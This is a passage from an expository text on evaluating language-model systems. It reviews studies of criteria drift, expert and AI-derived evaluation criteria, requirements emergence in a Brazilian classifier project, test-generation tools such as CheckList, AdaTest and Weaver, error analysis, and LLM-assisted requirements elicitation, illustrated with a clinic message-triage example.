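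Participants also **reinterpreted criteria they already had**. Two of them required extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted the rule to say "most" instead of "all". One of them twice graded an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such consistency is good practice when labelling data to a fixed standard, but here it led EvalGen to choose checks that matched a standard the participant had abandoned.

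The instruction about hashtags had two meanings. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out of the list, while another wanted it included without the symbol. Both received the same code, which checked the output for the hashtag character. Its results matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. A third participant saw outputs that kept the hashtags alongside outputs that named the company without one, and began to wonder which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. The prompt had been ambiguous from the start, much as it had always been unclear whether "flight" included cancelled flights, but people noticed the ambiguity only when they saw two outputs that handled it differently.

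At the end, four of the nine participants agreed that the checks aligned with their grades, four disagreed and one was neutral, with ratings ranging from 1 to 6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Shankar and colleagues put the low ratings down mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. Five participants said things like "I guess" while grading. The tool contributed too, because participants had to give a single thumbs up or down to an output that might meet one criterion and fail another. So did people's difficulty judging things like word counts by eye.

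The set-up probably exaggerated the drift in one respect, because nobody was going to use the lists of entities. A company that counts mentions of its brand wants Nike in the list however the tweet spells it, while somebody who indexes the people named in tweets does not want it at all. With a product requirement, the participants could have answered the hashtag question. On the other hand, 40 minutes with very short texts gives less opportunity for surprises than a year with real users. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants were adjusting them to the behaviour of one model, and a new model or prompt would start the process again. They compare this to the way a court's standards keep developing as new cases arrive, but one session with nine people cannot show whether the comparison holds.

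### What experts can say beforehand

Unlike the people grading tweets, a dietitian asked about breakfast cereal can draw on professional standards. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five registered dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. They also had five language models write criteria. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as diet advice for a woman with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. Participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about fifteen minutes reading answers from three models and revising their lists.

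The experts stated many requirements before they saw an answer. Dietitians set limits for added sugar, minimum amounts of protein and fibre, and acceptable calorie deficits. Teachers asked for the exact mistake in a student's working, such as dividing instead of subtracting. Lay people cared more about whether they could follow and use the answer, so they asked for plain words, clear headings, and food within their budget.

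All groups wrote or revised roughly as many criteria after reading the answers as before. Some of the experts' additions corrected errors. One dietitian thought the diets recommended in an answer could be harmful, so she added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Another wanted added sugar above 20% of the daily value called "high" instead of "likely high". A teacher who had read a full worked solution required that a hint stop after the first step.

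The dietitians also added criteria about presentation. Before seeing the answers, they wrote none about whether an answer was understandable; afterwards they averaged 4.2 each. The average number of new criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that seeing concrete answers may have narrowed people's attention. But the fall is weak evidence that the dietitians cared less about follow-up questions, because someone who had already written that the answer should ask about a patient's history had no reason to write it again.

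The models' requirements mostly restated the prompt at first, then described what the answers contained once the models had seen them. One model required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted the term left out. The comparison used 2024 models with a minimal prompt, so it provides little evidence about what current models could do.

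The lists also grew more alike. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required that answers say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts who had begun with clinical or mathematical precision started to ask for encouragement after reading encouraging answers. They may have recognised something they had always wanted, or they may have been writing down what they had just read. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the drift they observed is genuine or a kind of overfitting, which in machine learning means that a model fits its training examples too closely to work on new ones.

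### Deriving the criteria from the examples

If people find their criteria by looking at cases, a tool could examine some of the cases for them. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues built such a tool, Attune (*Who's Keeping Score?*, 2026). It scores texts on a scale, for example rating descriptions of simulated accident victims from 1 to 4 by severity of injury. A language model compares the texts in pairs, selecting which should score higher and generating reasons. Attune collects the reasons, merges duplicates into a list of criteria such as "unresponsive" or "respiratory distress", and assigns scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible. The user can then change a text's score, add or delete a criterion, or change a rule, and Attune scores everything again.

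Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation tried it for 35 to 40 minutes each. They found most of the derived criteria sensible. Five added one or two, among them an emergency surgeon who added age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for a child. The experts then hardly looked at the list again and spent their time on the scores and on how to combine the criteria. This seems to conflict with the behavior of the tweet graders, who kept revisiting their criteria. Perhaps the derived list was better, or perhaps people stop searching once they see a plausible list. Chopra and colleagues cannot tell which, because they had no group that worked without the list.

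Chopra and colleagues observed that three participants tried adding their own criteria, saw that no record met them, and were reassured that Attune's list was complete. But a criterion that no record meets may only show that the sample lacks such a case. If the clinic derived its criteria from messages sent before it took on children, "a baby with a fever" would match nothing but would still belong on the list. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities present in the records, and they regard the model's reasons as rationalisations after the fact.

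Written knowledge can also improve accuracy considerably. On 86 simulated patients, Attune matched the clinicians' scores 60% of the time without feedback and 63% after it received one correct example for each score. When the researchers supplied the written triage rules, it reached 86%. An ordinary scoring prompt optimised with the same rules reached 78%. In emergency triage, at least, the profession had already worked out most of what the examples could teach. For essays and product searches, telling Attune what share of the records should get each score helped slightly more than written rules did.

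### Discovery or adaptation

When people change their criteria after seeing outputs, they may be adapting to the sample they saw rather than discovering what they wanted.

There is good evidence that people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 practitioners at IBM write criteria for a language model that judged other models' outputs. When practitioners scored outputs one at a time, their most common revision was to make a criterion more specific, which accounted for 37% of changes. For example, one person summarising an article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind* required a good summary to describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date, a criterion that would not work for any other article. Ashktorab and colleagues concluded that such criteria would not generalise, though they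 did not test them on a larger set. After reading the AI judge's explanations, some participants also changed their expected answers to match the judge's.

The mix of cases people see can also shift their standard without anyone noticing. In an experiment reported in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people widened their idea of what counts as mental illness when clear cases became rarer, although the effects were small. The direction of the shift is hard to predict. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* summarises experiments in which observers became either more or less reluctant to say "yes" when targets were rare, depending partly on whether they learned after each case if they had been right. So a doctor who grades a batch with few real emergencies might start to count milder complaints as urgent, or start to miss the serious ones.

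Revising a prompt after seeing its outputs does not reliably improve it. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people each revised a data-labelling prompt four times, each time after reading a sample of the model's labels but without knowing the right answers. Nine ended with a more accurate prompt, ten with a less accurate one, and one with no change. Six of the ten people who read 50 items per round improved their prompts, compared with three of the ten who read ten items. The experiment measured the prompts, not the criteria in people's heads, but it shows that people can make changes that seem sensible after looking at outputs and still end up with a worse prompt.

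Some revisions are concessions to what the current model can do, rather than discoveries or adaptations to a sample. The two participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have decided that an occasional exception does no harm, or they may have settled for what this model could deliver. Showing them a model that extracts only proper nouns would help distinguish the two explanations. If they then went back to "all", the relaxed version was a concession. A concession can be reasonable, but the team should record it as one, because otherwise nobody will think to withdraw it when a better model arrives.

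Separating discovery from adaptation requires varying the sample and then testing the criteria on new cases. Suppose the clinic borrows 18 doctors from neighbouring practices. Each doctor writes criteria for what makes a message urgent before seeing any messages. Six then grade 100 messages from January, six grade 100 from July, and the last six get the same amount of time to think but no messages. All 18 then revise their criteria. A week later, they all grade the same 100 new messages, drawn from the whole year, without looking at their criteria. Somebody else applies each doctor's first and revised criteria to those messages and counts how often each version gives the same grade as the doctor.

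If the doctors discovered what they wanted, their revised criteria should predict their grades on the new messages better than their first criteria did, and the January and July lists of criteria should have become more alike. If they adapted their criteria to the messages they saw, the revised criteria should fit that batch but predict grades on the new one no better than the first criteria did, or the January and July doctors should grade the same new messages differently. The group without messages shows how much of the change comes from thinking longer. Szymanski and colleagues had no such group, so some of the criteria that appeared after the answers might have appeared anyway.

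As a further check, the team can slip in some messages that the doctors have graded before. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used this method in a study where people rated research ideas in two waves, with some ideas from the first wave rated again in the second. Since those ideas were the same, any general change in their ratings had to come from the raters, and the researchers could subtract it before asking whether the system that produced the new ideas had improved. The clinic's team would also need to know how often a doctor contradicts her own earlier grade for no particular reason, which happens in any kind of grading.

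None of the studies of criteria drift has run the full comparison, so the share of drift that is discovery remains unknown. The dietitian objected to harmful diets because of knowledge she had long before she read the answer, and she would presumably object to any answer that recommended them. The demand for a dress and a price, by contrast, depends entirely on one article. A team can often sort its own revisions by asking whether the reason for a new criterion would still hold if the output that prompted it had never come up.

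### Fifteen months with a Brazilian text classifier

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two and have no budget, superiors or deadline. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes the same process on a small scale in a working team. Experts compared a chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores, and their disagreements with some of the scores prompted the team to clarify wording, adjust scales and add guidance. The developers later felt they had a reasonable sense of how the experts would apply the criteria. Developers who stand in for the experts save them time, but know only how the experts reacted to earlier outputs.

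*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) provides a much longer record, covering work on a classifier for Brazil's national participation platform from January 2025 to March 2026. Citizens use the platform to propose public policies, and by the end of that period it held over 60,000 proposals. Officials have to read and answer them, and the classifier was meant to sort them by theme. Ferreira was a machine learning engineer on the team that built the classifier. He also conducted the study's interviews and analysed decisions he had taken part in.

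The researchers collected all 43 artifacts they could find: 15 code commits, ten entries in the task tracker, seven meeting notes, six notebooks and five presentations. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from these artifacts. They then interviewed five people from the team's side and a former director from the government body that had requested the platform, for about 68 minutes each on average. They counted an item as formalised if a tracker entry or a meeting note stated it explicitly.

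| What the item concerns | Reconstructed | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| What the software should do | 21 | 13 |
| Other qualities and limits, such as the hardware it must run on | 12 | 6 |
| When an output or deliverable counts as accepted | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the solution | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

Of the 95 items, 57 had not been recorded even as a line in a meeting note. The paper's title slightly overstates this, because the researchers recovered those 57 from scripts, slides and notebooks, where somebody had in a sense written them down. But an official could not have learned what the project was trying to achieve by reading code, and none of the 17 success criteria appeared anywhere as a stated aim.

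Part of the reason is how the project began. AI was not in the agreed work plan. The team offered it, and the requesting body, in its former director's words, "just gave the OK". The goals were as broad as those in the surveys of other companies, and nobody had decided whether the themes were for officials who write reports or for citizens who look for proposals.

The team first used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, without a predefined list of themes. The team could measure how coherent and how diverse the resulting clusters were, but no requirement specified how to trade one against the other. One engineer worried that officials would find the themes too much work to interpret. Someone had to define categories, and the requesting body, the team and the moderators passed a dictionary of them back and forth. It seemed nearly done when, as the project's coordinator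 recalled, the response came: "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view."

People could reject a category when they saw it, even though they could not say what would make one useful. But the team could not tell from the rejection what to use instead, and it exposed a disagreement about what the categories were for and who had the authority to decide.

The impasse ended with a government taxonomy, the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government (VCGE, its Portuguese initials), a list of policy areas that the federal administration already used. The former director said the requesting body had suggested it as the best available, though that body didn't think it was good. A political scientist on the team also claimed to have suggested it, because it was valid for any agency and let the team explain where the themes came from when someone asked. An engineer valued it because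 officials knew the names.

The team first fed VCGE terms into the topic model. The VCGE started as a point of comparison but became the standard for judging topics, and it helped persuade the team to switch to a supervised classifier, a model trained on proposals already labelled with the right category. The labelled proposals let the team measure how often the model was right, but not whether the categories were useful. The former director criticised the list as "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen", and no interviewee reported that anyone had checked it with citizens.

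Another expectation came up during the research itself, when Ferreira showed the former director a table of results and the director asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" A proposal about domestic violence might belong under several policies, and the director said that multiple categories had come up before. The team had limited the output to two for simplicity. The way the interviewer presented the table may have partly prompted the question, but the expectation was an old one that no one had turned into a requirement.

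More requirements appeared when the model had to work with other systems. The product needed three categories, each with a score, but the model returned one category with three scores. The team had run the model on GPUs in its laboratory, but the state-owned company that hosts the platform had none available, so the model had to run on CPUs. To sort the proposals already on the platform, the team had to write to a production table for which it had no credentials. While preparing data, the team also found business rules that neither it nor the product team had known about and that people had applied inconsistently. Ferreira and colleagues add that some of these changes only corrected defects or hasty decisions and do not count as new requirements.

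The team had several ways to judge the classifier but no agreed threshold for accepting it. The political scientist had expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined one. Engineers could report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but found that it meant little to the people who had to decide. Experts who read a sample said the results were "still very far off", without saying what would be good enough. Acceptance also involved a political judgment about whether the system was mature enough not to damage the platform's credibility. At one point the team thought the system was ready, but an election calendar blocked its release. The researchers found no evidence that the supervised classifier ever went into production or that anyone evaluated how useful it was to its intended users.

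Ferreira's position gave the study access to every commit and meeting note, which an outsider would probably not have obtained. It also meant that participants were talking to a colleague, and that someone with a stake in the project decided which episodes mattered. The second author reviewed all the interview coding, which led to changes in 19 places, but the researchers did not send their findings back to the participants. They spoke to no citizens or ministry officials and had no documents from the government side. The claim that the government endorsed the work without really backing it therefore rests largely on the people who wanted more backing, though the former director agreed that AI had not been a priority.

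The paper's own counts also only loosely support its claim that requirements emerged mainly from experiments and integration. Of the 95 items, 36 first appear in the first phase of the project and 29 in the fourth, and Ferreira and colleagues note that these were the phases in which tracker entries set out the work. The dates show when somebody recorded a requirement, which may be long after somebody thought of it. The evidence of late emergence is better for the most important requirement, the list of categories, because several people described the turn to the VCGE. However, only the coordinator told the story of the rejected dictionary.

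### What a team can still ask for in advance

Asking people for requirements before modelling is still useful, because much of what surprised the Brazilian team was knowable at the start. The team could have asked what hardware the model would run on before any model existed, and the project's earliest records already mention limits of the environment. The question of who decides on the categories might not have had an answer, but asking it in the first month would have revealed that. The team missed these issues because it didn't ask about them, whereas the doctor could not have given her headache rule in reply to any question the team was likely to think of.

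Szymanski and colleagues advise asking experts for criteria before they see any output, so that the answers reflect the standards of the profession rather than one model's outputs. The participant who wanted everyone to read twenty examples first gave the opposite advice. A team can follow both by asking for criteria before and after showing the outputs, and keeping both lists. It can then ask whether each difference between them is a newly discovered requirement, a concession to what the model can do, or an accident of which examples were shown.

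The evidence counts against treating the first list of criteria as final. If a contract fixes every criterion at signing, people will have to either accept a product they have since learned is wrong or reopen the contract. It is more realistic to agree on when a second round will happen, who may change the criteria, and how they will record changes. Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a field to every experiment report for any requirement that the experiment revealed. After a change, the team also has to grade earlier outputs again, or its records will mix two standards.

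Freedom to revise has an obvious danger, which is that a team under pressure can relax its criteria until the product passes. The usual protection is to stop revising at some point and judge the product on outputs that nobody used to form the criteria. (Which inputs to include, and where to put the pass mark, are separate problems with methods of their own.)

Finally, people can look at cases before anyone trains a model. The clinic has two years of old messages, and its doctors could spend an afternoon sorting a hundred of them by hand. They would need to look again later, because this would not reveal the trained model's particular mistakes. But it would probably have turned up the patient with three headaches. Her case affects what the model needs to read as well as the definition of "urgent", because a model that reads one message at a time cannot detect that she has written before. If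 the doctor mentions this in the first week, the programmers can include each patient's earlier messages in the training data, whereas after the launch they would have to build a different model.

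## Methods for finding out what to test

Sorting old messages finds only the cases those messages contain. If a clinic that used to treat only adults starts treating children, its old messages won't include a baby with a fever. Somebody has to add that case to the list by thinking about who falls ill and how.

One way to find things to test is to start from knowledge of the domain, for example by asking what makes a message urgent, and split each answer into more specific cases. Another is to read what the system did with real inputs and look for what its mistakes have in common. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, count both among the existing methods, but complain that most of these methods take a lot of experts' time and that people often apply them unsystematically. They call the thing to look for a capability, which is a specific behaviour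 that people expect of a model, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs. To test a capability, the team collects inputs that require it and measures how often the model fails on them, because any model makes some mistakes.

### Tools that help people write tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted ideas from ordinary software testing to models that process text. In their method, CheckList, the tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as coping with negation, typing errors or people's names, and each column is one of three kinds of test:

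- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with obvious answers. The clinic's model should not flag "I have no chest pain and feel fine".
- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the patient's name, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way if it moves it at all. Adding "and now my left arm is numb" must not remove a flag.

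Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so nobody has to label the messages first. Templates turn one test sentence into hundreds by swapping words.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a later tool that works in a loop. A language model proposes tests, and a person keeps the valid ones, sorts them into groups, and steers the model towards better ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that, across eight tasks, people were five to ten times more effective at finding bugs with AdaTest than with earlier methods. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar approach to images. The tester describes a group of pictures in words, and the tool retrieves matching ones from a very large collection.

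Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) object in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that tools like these help people write tests but leave them to decide by intuition what to test. Someone who finds one failure tends to look for more of the same nearby. Ribeiro and Wu's team had called their own list of capabilities a starting point. The list covers language in general, so using it would lead the clinic to test "no chest pain" but not to test anything about insulin.

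The objection is a little unfair, because CheckList's user study suggests that even a general list helps people choose what to test. Eighteen people spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six were given short descriptions of the capabilities, and six were given both the descriptions and the templates.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
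|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Tests that exposed a bug worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but added less than one serious bug per person. Most of the gain came from the list, which is easy to hand out. The groups were small and participants judged the severity of the bugs they found, although another person who re-rated the bugs reached nearly the same totals.

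### Weaver: working down from a single phrase

Yang and Rustogi's team built Weaver, a tool that helps people decide what to test. The user types a seed concept, a phrase that stands for the task, such as "online toxicity" for a model that detects abusive posts. Weaver then prompts a language model for related concepts, including types of online toxicity, its causes, the motives behind it, and ways to do it. The prompts follow 25 relations from ConceptNet, a public database that links everyday concepts. One result is "spreading misinformation", which a tester who equates toxicity with insults might never have considered.

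Weaver then repeats the same requests for the concepts the model has returned, producing two layers with around 500 concepts within about half a minute. At the deeper level, each request also includes the concept's relation to the one above it, because a word on its own may have several meanings.

Few people would read 500 concepts, so Weaver starts by recommending ten. They should be relevant to the seed, and they should differ from one another, since ten versions of the same idea would waste the user's time. Weaver treats the candidates as points in a graph G, with a line between every two points. Each point has a weight for relevance, and each line has a weight for how much its two concepts differ. Weaver looks for the group G′ of k concepts that has the highest value of

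w_E(G′) + α · w_V(G′)

where w_E(G′) adds up the differences within the group, w_V(G′) adds up the relevance of its members, and α is a positive number that sets how much relevance counts. To measure difference, a small model converts each concept into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Weaver calculates the distance between the lists. To measure relevance, it puts the concept into the sentence "[concept] often occurs in the context of [seed]" and uses an older language model, GPT-2, to calculate how probable that sentence is.

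There are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick ten concepts from 500, so instead of comparing them all, Weaver uses a greedy procedure, which takes the best step each time without looking ahead. It starts with every candidate and scores each one by adding its weighted relevance to its differences from all the other remaining candidates. It removes the lowest-scoring candidate, recalculates the other scores, and repeats until k candidates are left. The result is not always the best possible group.

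This example applies the procedure to four candidates for the clinic, with k = 2, α = 1 and invented numbers. Chest pain and chest tightness differ by 0.1, each differs from running out of insulin by 0.7, and parking differs from the other three by 0.8.

| Candidate | Relevance | Score among four | Score among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Chest tightness | 0.8 | 2.4 (removed) | |
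| Running out of insulin | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Parking at the clinic | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 (removed) |

Chest tightness is removed first, although it is highly relevant, because it nearly duplicates chest pain. Parking is removed next because it has very little to do with urgency.

The user sees the recommended concepts as a tree. Opening "chest pain" shows related concepts, which might include chest tightness. Users can also ask for more suggestions, correct or delete them, add their own, and select those worth testing. AdaTest then helps them write the test cases, though any other method would also work.

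### More concepts, but no more failures

Weaver's developers tested its coverage by comparing its output with lists of concepts that people had already judged relevant to four tasks: detecting hateful memes, detecting pedestrians, deciding whether a text supports feminism, and deciding whether a text supports action on climate change. On average, Weaver's output included 90.6% of the known concepts. The developers also checked 50 links from each task by hand and found 80.5% of them valid.

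The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because a concept counted as covered if it appeared anywhere among the hundreds Weaver had generated, even if a user would have had to open several branches to see it. The lists also contained only what people had thought of. For the feminism and climate tasks, those people were participants in the team's own study who were working without Weaver at the time. The figure therefore shows that Weaver rarely misses what a group of people would collectively come up with. It doesn't show how often Weaver finds an important case that nobody in the group had considered, which is the main reason to want such a tool.

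Many of the concepts it missed combined two others. For example, the output for climate change contained "fossil fuel uses" and "developing countries" but not fossil fuel use in developing countries. The clinic's headache rule also combines two concepts, a mild symptom and a third message in a week.

For the user study, 20 graduate students each tested two tasks for half an hour apiece, one with Weaver and one without. They had AdaTest both times, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks and tools. In each half-hour, participants spent 25 minutes testing a version of ChatGPT and five minutes choosing concepts worth testing later. With Weaver they identified 57.6% more concepts. These also covered a wider range, reaching 47.7% more clusters when the researchers grouped similar concepts together. But participants found about eleven failing test cases with or without Weaver.

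Yang and colleagues attribute the equal number of failures to the time it takes to write tests. They expect that in a longer session people without Weaver would run out of ideas while people with it would keep finding bugs. That is plausible, since participants without it increasingly returned to areas they had already covered. But nobody ran the longer session, and the result could also mean that the additional concepts were no more likely to reveal a failure than the ones people think of unaided. Selecting a concept from a list is also easier than inventing one, which may account for part of the 57.6%.

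The count of failures may also have been too crude to show a benefit. The CheckList study defined a bug as a whole test, such as one for negation, that exposed a serious problem, while the Weaver study counted single failing inputs. A team learns much less from eleven failures of one kind than from eleven of different kinds, but the count would be the same. The Weaver study therefore gives good evidence that Weaver broadens what people consider, but no evidence that it leads them to more failures or more serious ones.

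The suggestions also drew attention away from some subjects. In the feminism task, participants with Weaver explored violence far more often than those without it, but rarely touched on science and engineering, which several unaided participants thought of. The researchers suspect that the suggestions anchored the participants who saw them. If the clinic used such a tool, its nurses should write their own list before seeing its suggestions.

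Two developers also tried Weaver on products they were building, and for one of them the most useful step was finding a seed. This developer was writing a tool that explains unfamiliar code, and began with "challenges for summarizing a code script". The suggestions were too general to help. After some thought, the developer realised that the tool was for beginners, mainly in data visualisation, and a seed that said so brought up much better concepts. It was the first time the developer had stated the goal explicitly, and by then it was too late to redesign the product around it. (The researchers sat with each developer for about three hours, so some of the credit may belong to the conversation.)

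Weaver can only draw on what its language model has learned. The team used a model from 2022, and a current one would probably have learned more about medicine. But it still would not have learned that this clinic's phones switch to an answering machine at five, or that many of its patients work night shifts.

### Working up from errors

Teams that build on language models more often use a method called error analysis. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who was first author on the study that named criteria drift, have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Their guide, *AI Evals*, calls error analysis the most important part of evaluation.

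One method begins with traces, which are complete records of what a system did in response to a user, including any documents it looked up and any other software it used. The team gathers about a hundred varied traces. Somebody who knows the domain reads at least 30 of them and writes a free-form note on whatever is wrong, without a list of criteria. If one mistake leads to others, the reader can note only the first. The reader leaves the cause for later and also records problems that are not the model's fault. For example, if an assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader notes the missing link even if the assistant has no way to fetch one.

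The team then groups similar notes into categories and counts them. At the clinic, a doctor might have written "missed, daughter writing about her mother" and "missed, husband describes wife's fall". These notes suggest a category, messages from relatives, that the manager didn't mention in the request.

After reading the first 30 traces, the team may use a language model to search the rest for similar failures, and a person accepts or rejects each of its suggestions. Husain and Shankar advise against using the model sooner because its guesses can bias the person reading the traces, as Weaver's suggestions seem to have done. The team stops when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing categories, and reads a fresh batch after any major change to the product.

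The team should build automatic checks only after that. Husain and Shankar advise against eval-driven development, in which a team writes evals (repeatable tests of an AI product) before building the feature they test. They argue that a language model can fail in so many ways that nobody can predict which will matter, so a team that tries will spend its time measuring things that don't affect users. They make an exception for definite constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor.

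*An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, an essay on Eugene Yan's website, recommends that a team define success through evals before it develops a feature, then run them after every change. The essay points out that machine learning teams have worked this way for decades, since they build models against test sets that already exist.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The essay also tells teams to look at data first and aim their evals at the failures they find. And a test set differs from a check for one imagined failure. The clinic can have doctors mark 500 old messages before anyone trains a model, and those marks will be useful however the model fails. Spending a month on an automatic judge of whether replies sound caring would be much riskier if nobody has yet seen an uncaring reply.

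The effort of building checks explains much of Husain and Shankar's position. They estimate that a check which relies on a language model's judgment needs 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure, as well as regular maintenance, so it makes sense to wait for evidence before building one. But the argument for waiting is weak when a test takes little effort. A doctor, for example, can write five messages about babies with fevers and run them through the model in ten minutes.

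### Failures that a sample will not contain

Reading traces is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure affects a share p of messages, a random sample of n messages will contain no examples of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 100 messages therefore has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing a failure that affects one message in a thousand. The doctor would have to read roughly 3,000 messages, more than a week's worth at 400 a day, for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Yet the same failure would affect about 146 messages a year.

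A reader who stops after many traces with nothing new can still miss a rare failure. If the team ranks failure categories by frequency without weighing severity, a clumsy greeting that occurs every day will rank above a missed stroke.

Failures that depend on several conditions are rarer still. Suppose the model fails only on Spanish messages written by a relative. If each condition holds for one message in 50 and the two are independent, one message in 2,500 meets both.

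Some cases are missing from the data. In their paper on capabilities, Yang and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector trained and tested on pictures taken on sunny days, possibly with no wheelchair users in them. Its test results would look good, but a car that relied on it would be likely to cause accidents. Reading through the detector's errors would not reveal the problem, because the missing cases would produce no errors to read, but almost anyone who listed the kinds of people who cross a road would soon think of wheelchair users.

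Husain and Shankar accept that a small random batch can miss rare cases, so they recommend also searching for traces with particular features, such as retries or unusual length, while always keeping some random ones in the batch. They also recommend artificial inputs when a product has no users yet or a known failure seldom occurs. The team first chooses a few dimensions along which inputs vary, which at the clinic might be the writer, the language and the symptom. It then writes about 20 combinations by hand, such as "relative, Spanish, chest pain". A language model adds more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each into a message. Husain and Shankar warn that in medicine and other high-stakes fields, such messages often lack the subtlety of real ones.

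This method still uses domain knowledge, because teams following the guide start with hypotheses about what could fail and choose the dimensions to match. The remaining dispute is mainly about when an imagined failure deserves a permanent automatic check. A reasonable rule is to try a few inputs by hand first and build the check if the model fails on them, or if a failure would do serious harm.

That last condition conflicts with their advice to run a check less often, or retire it, once everything keeps passing. For most checks this saves money. But a check on whether the model still flags a baby with a fever may pass for two years and then fail after someone edits the prompt, and the clinic would want to know that day.

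Neither side has much evidence about which direction finds more failures. Husain and Shankar describe their recommendations as opinions, drawn from their own projects, about what works in most cases. The Weaver study compared people who had suggestions with people who had none, and nobody in it read traces from a working product. An experiment could give two teams the same product and the same number of hours, with one team reading traces and the other working down from the domain. It could settle much of the question if it counted distinct failures and weighted them by severity.

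### Language models that help people state requirements

Weaver uses a language model in place of the domain expert. Three studies from 2026 instead used a model to help the people who have the requirements express what they want.

In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, published in January 2026, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues asked 26 software students and professionals in Germany what they would want from a new program for writing code. Each participant wrote five requirements as user stories, 130 in all. GPT-4o then rewrote the stories using details such as each person's education and work experience, and the participants compared the new versions with their own.

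They preferred the rewrites on all four measures, which were readability, clarity of the reasons given, lack of ambiguity, and how well the statement matched what they meant. They said the rewrite added something important that they had not mentioned for 43% of the statements, and helped them understand their own requirement for 35%. They reported factual or logical errors in only seven of the 130.

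Six of those seven reports came from the ten most experienced participants, who had written 50 of the statements. The other 16 participants, who had written 80, made only one report. Unless the model happened to make more mistakes for the experts, some of the less experienced participants probably approved errors they did not recognise. The clinic manager would have the same difficulty with medical questions.

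The participants also knew that an AI had written the new versions, and nobody else judged the result. The study had no comparison group that revised its own statements without a model, so part of the improvement might have come from simply taking a second look. The subject suited the model, because programs for writing code are familiar and many people have written about what they want from them.

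The 43% is the hardest figure to interpret because the questionnaire could not distinguish people who already had a requirement in mind from people who were persuaded by the suggestion. Mircea and colleagues take the figure to mean that the model brought out knowledge people had but had not put into words. But some people may have agreed with sensible suggestions that were new to them. A nurse who asked for "urgent messages at the top" might read "with the reason for the flag shown beside each message" and feel that she had meant this all along, even if she had never thought of it.

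A good interviewer would have asked the nurse what she needs to see beside each message, without proposing an answer. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well language models do this. Doctoral students wrote out the full requirements for 101 websites from detailed descriptions, then removed details to create the kind of short request a client might make. This left 632 hidden requirements, or about six per website. One language model played the interviewer and could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. Another played the client. It was given the hidden requirements but revealed one only when the interviewer asked a relevant question.

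The best of seven models uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. The other six uncovered between 7% and 20%, depending on the model and on whether it wrote out its reasoning before each question. Most stopped early, some after about four questions, which was too few to cover six requirements even if every question had found one. When GPT-5.2 did not write out its reasoning, it used nearly all 20 questions but found only 13%. Hardly any model asked about visual style, and all of them scored 1% or less in that category.

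The researchers checked the simulated client by replaying 33 real interviews with it in place of the human client. Its decisions about when to reveal a requirement agreed well with those of the human clients (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The simulation left out much of what makes interviews difficult. Its client had a fixed list of wishes and could state each one perfectly when asked, whereas real clients often find out what they want only when they see a first version. The near-zero score for style may mean that the models overlook taste, or that they skipped questions many real clients could not answer without a picture. No human interviewers attempted the same 101 cases, so it is unclear whether 32% is poor. The seven models have since had stronger successors.

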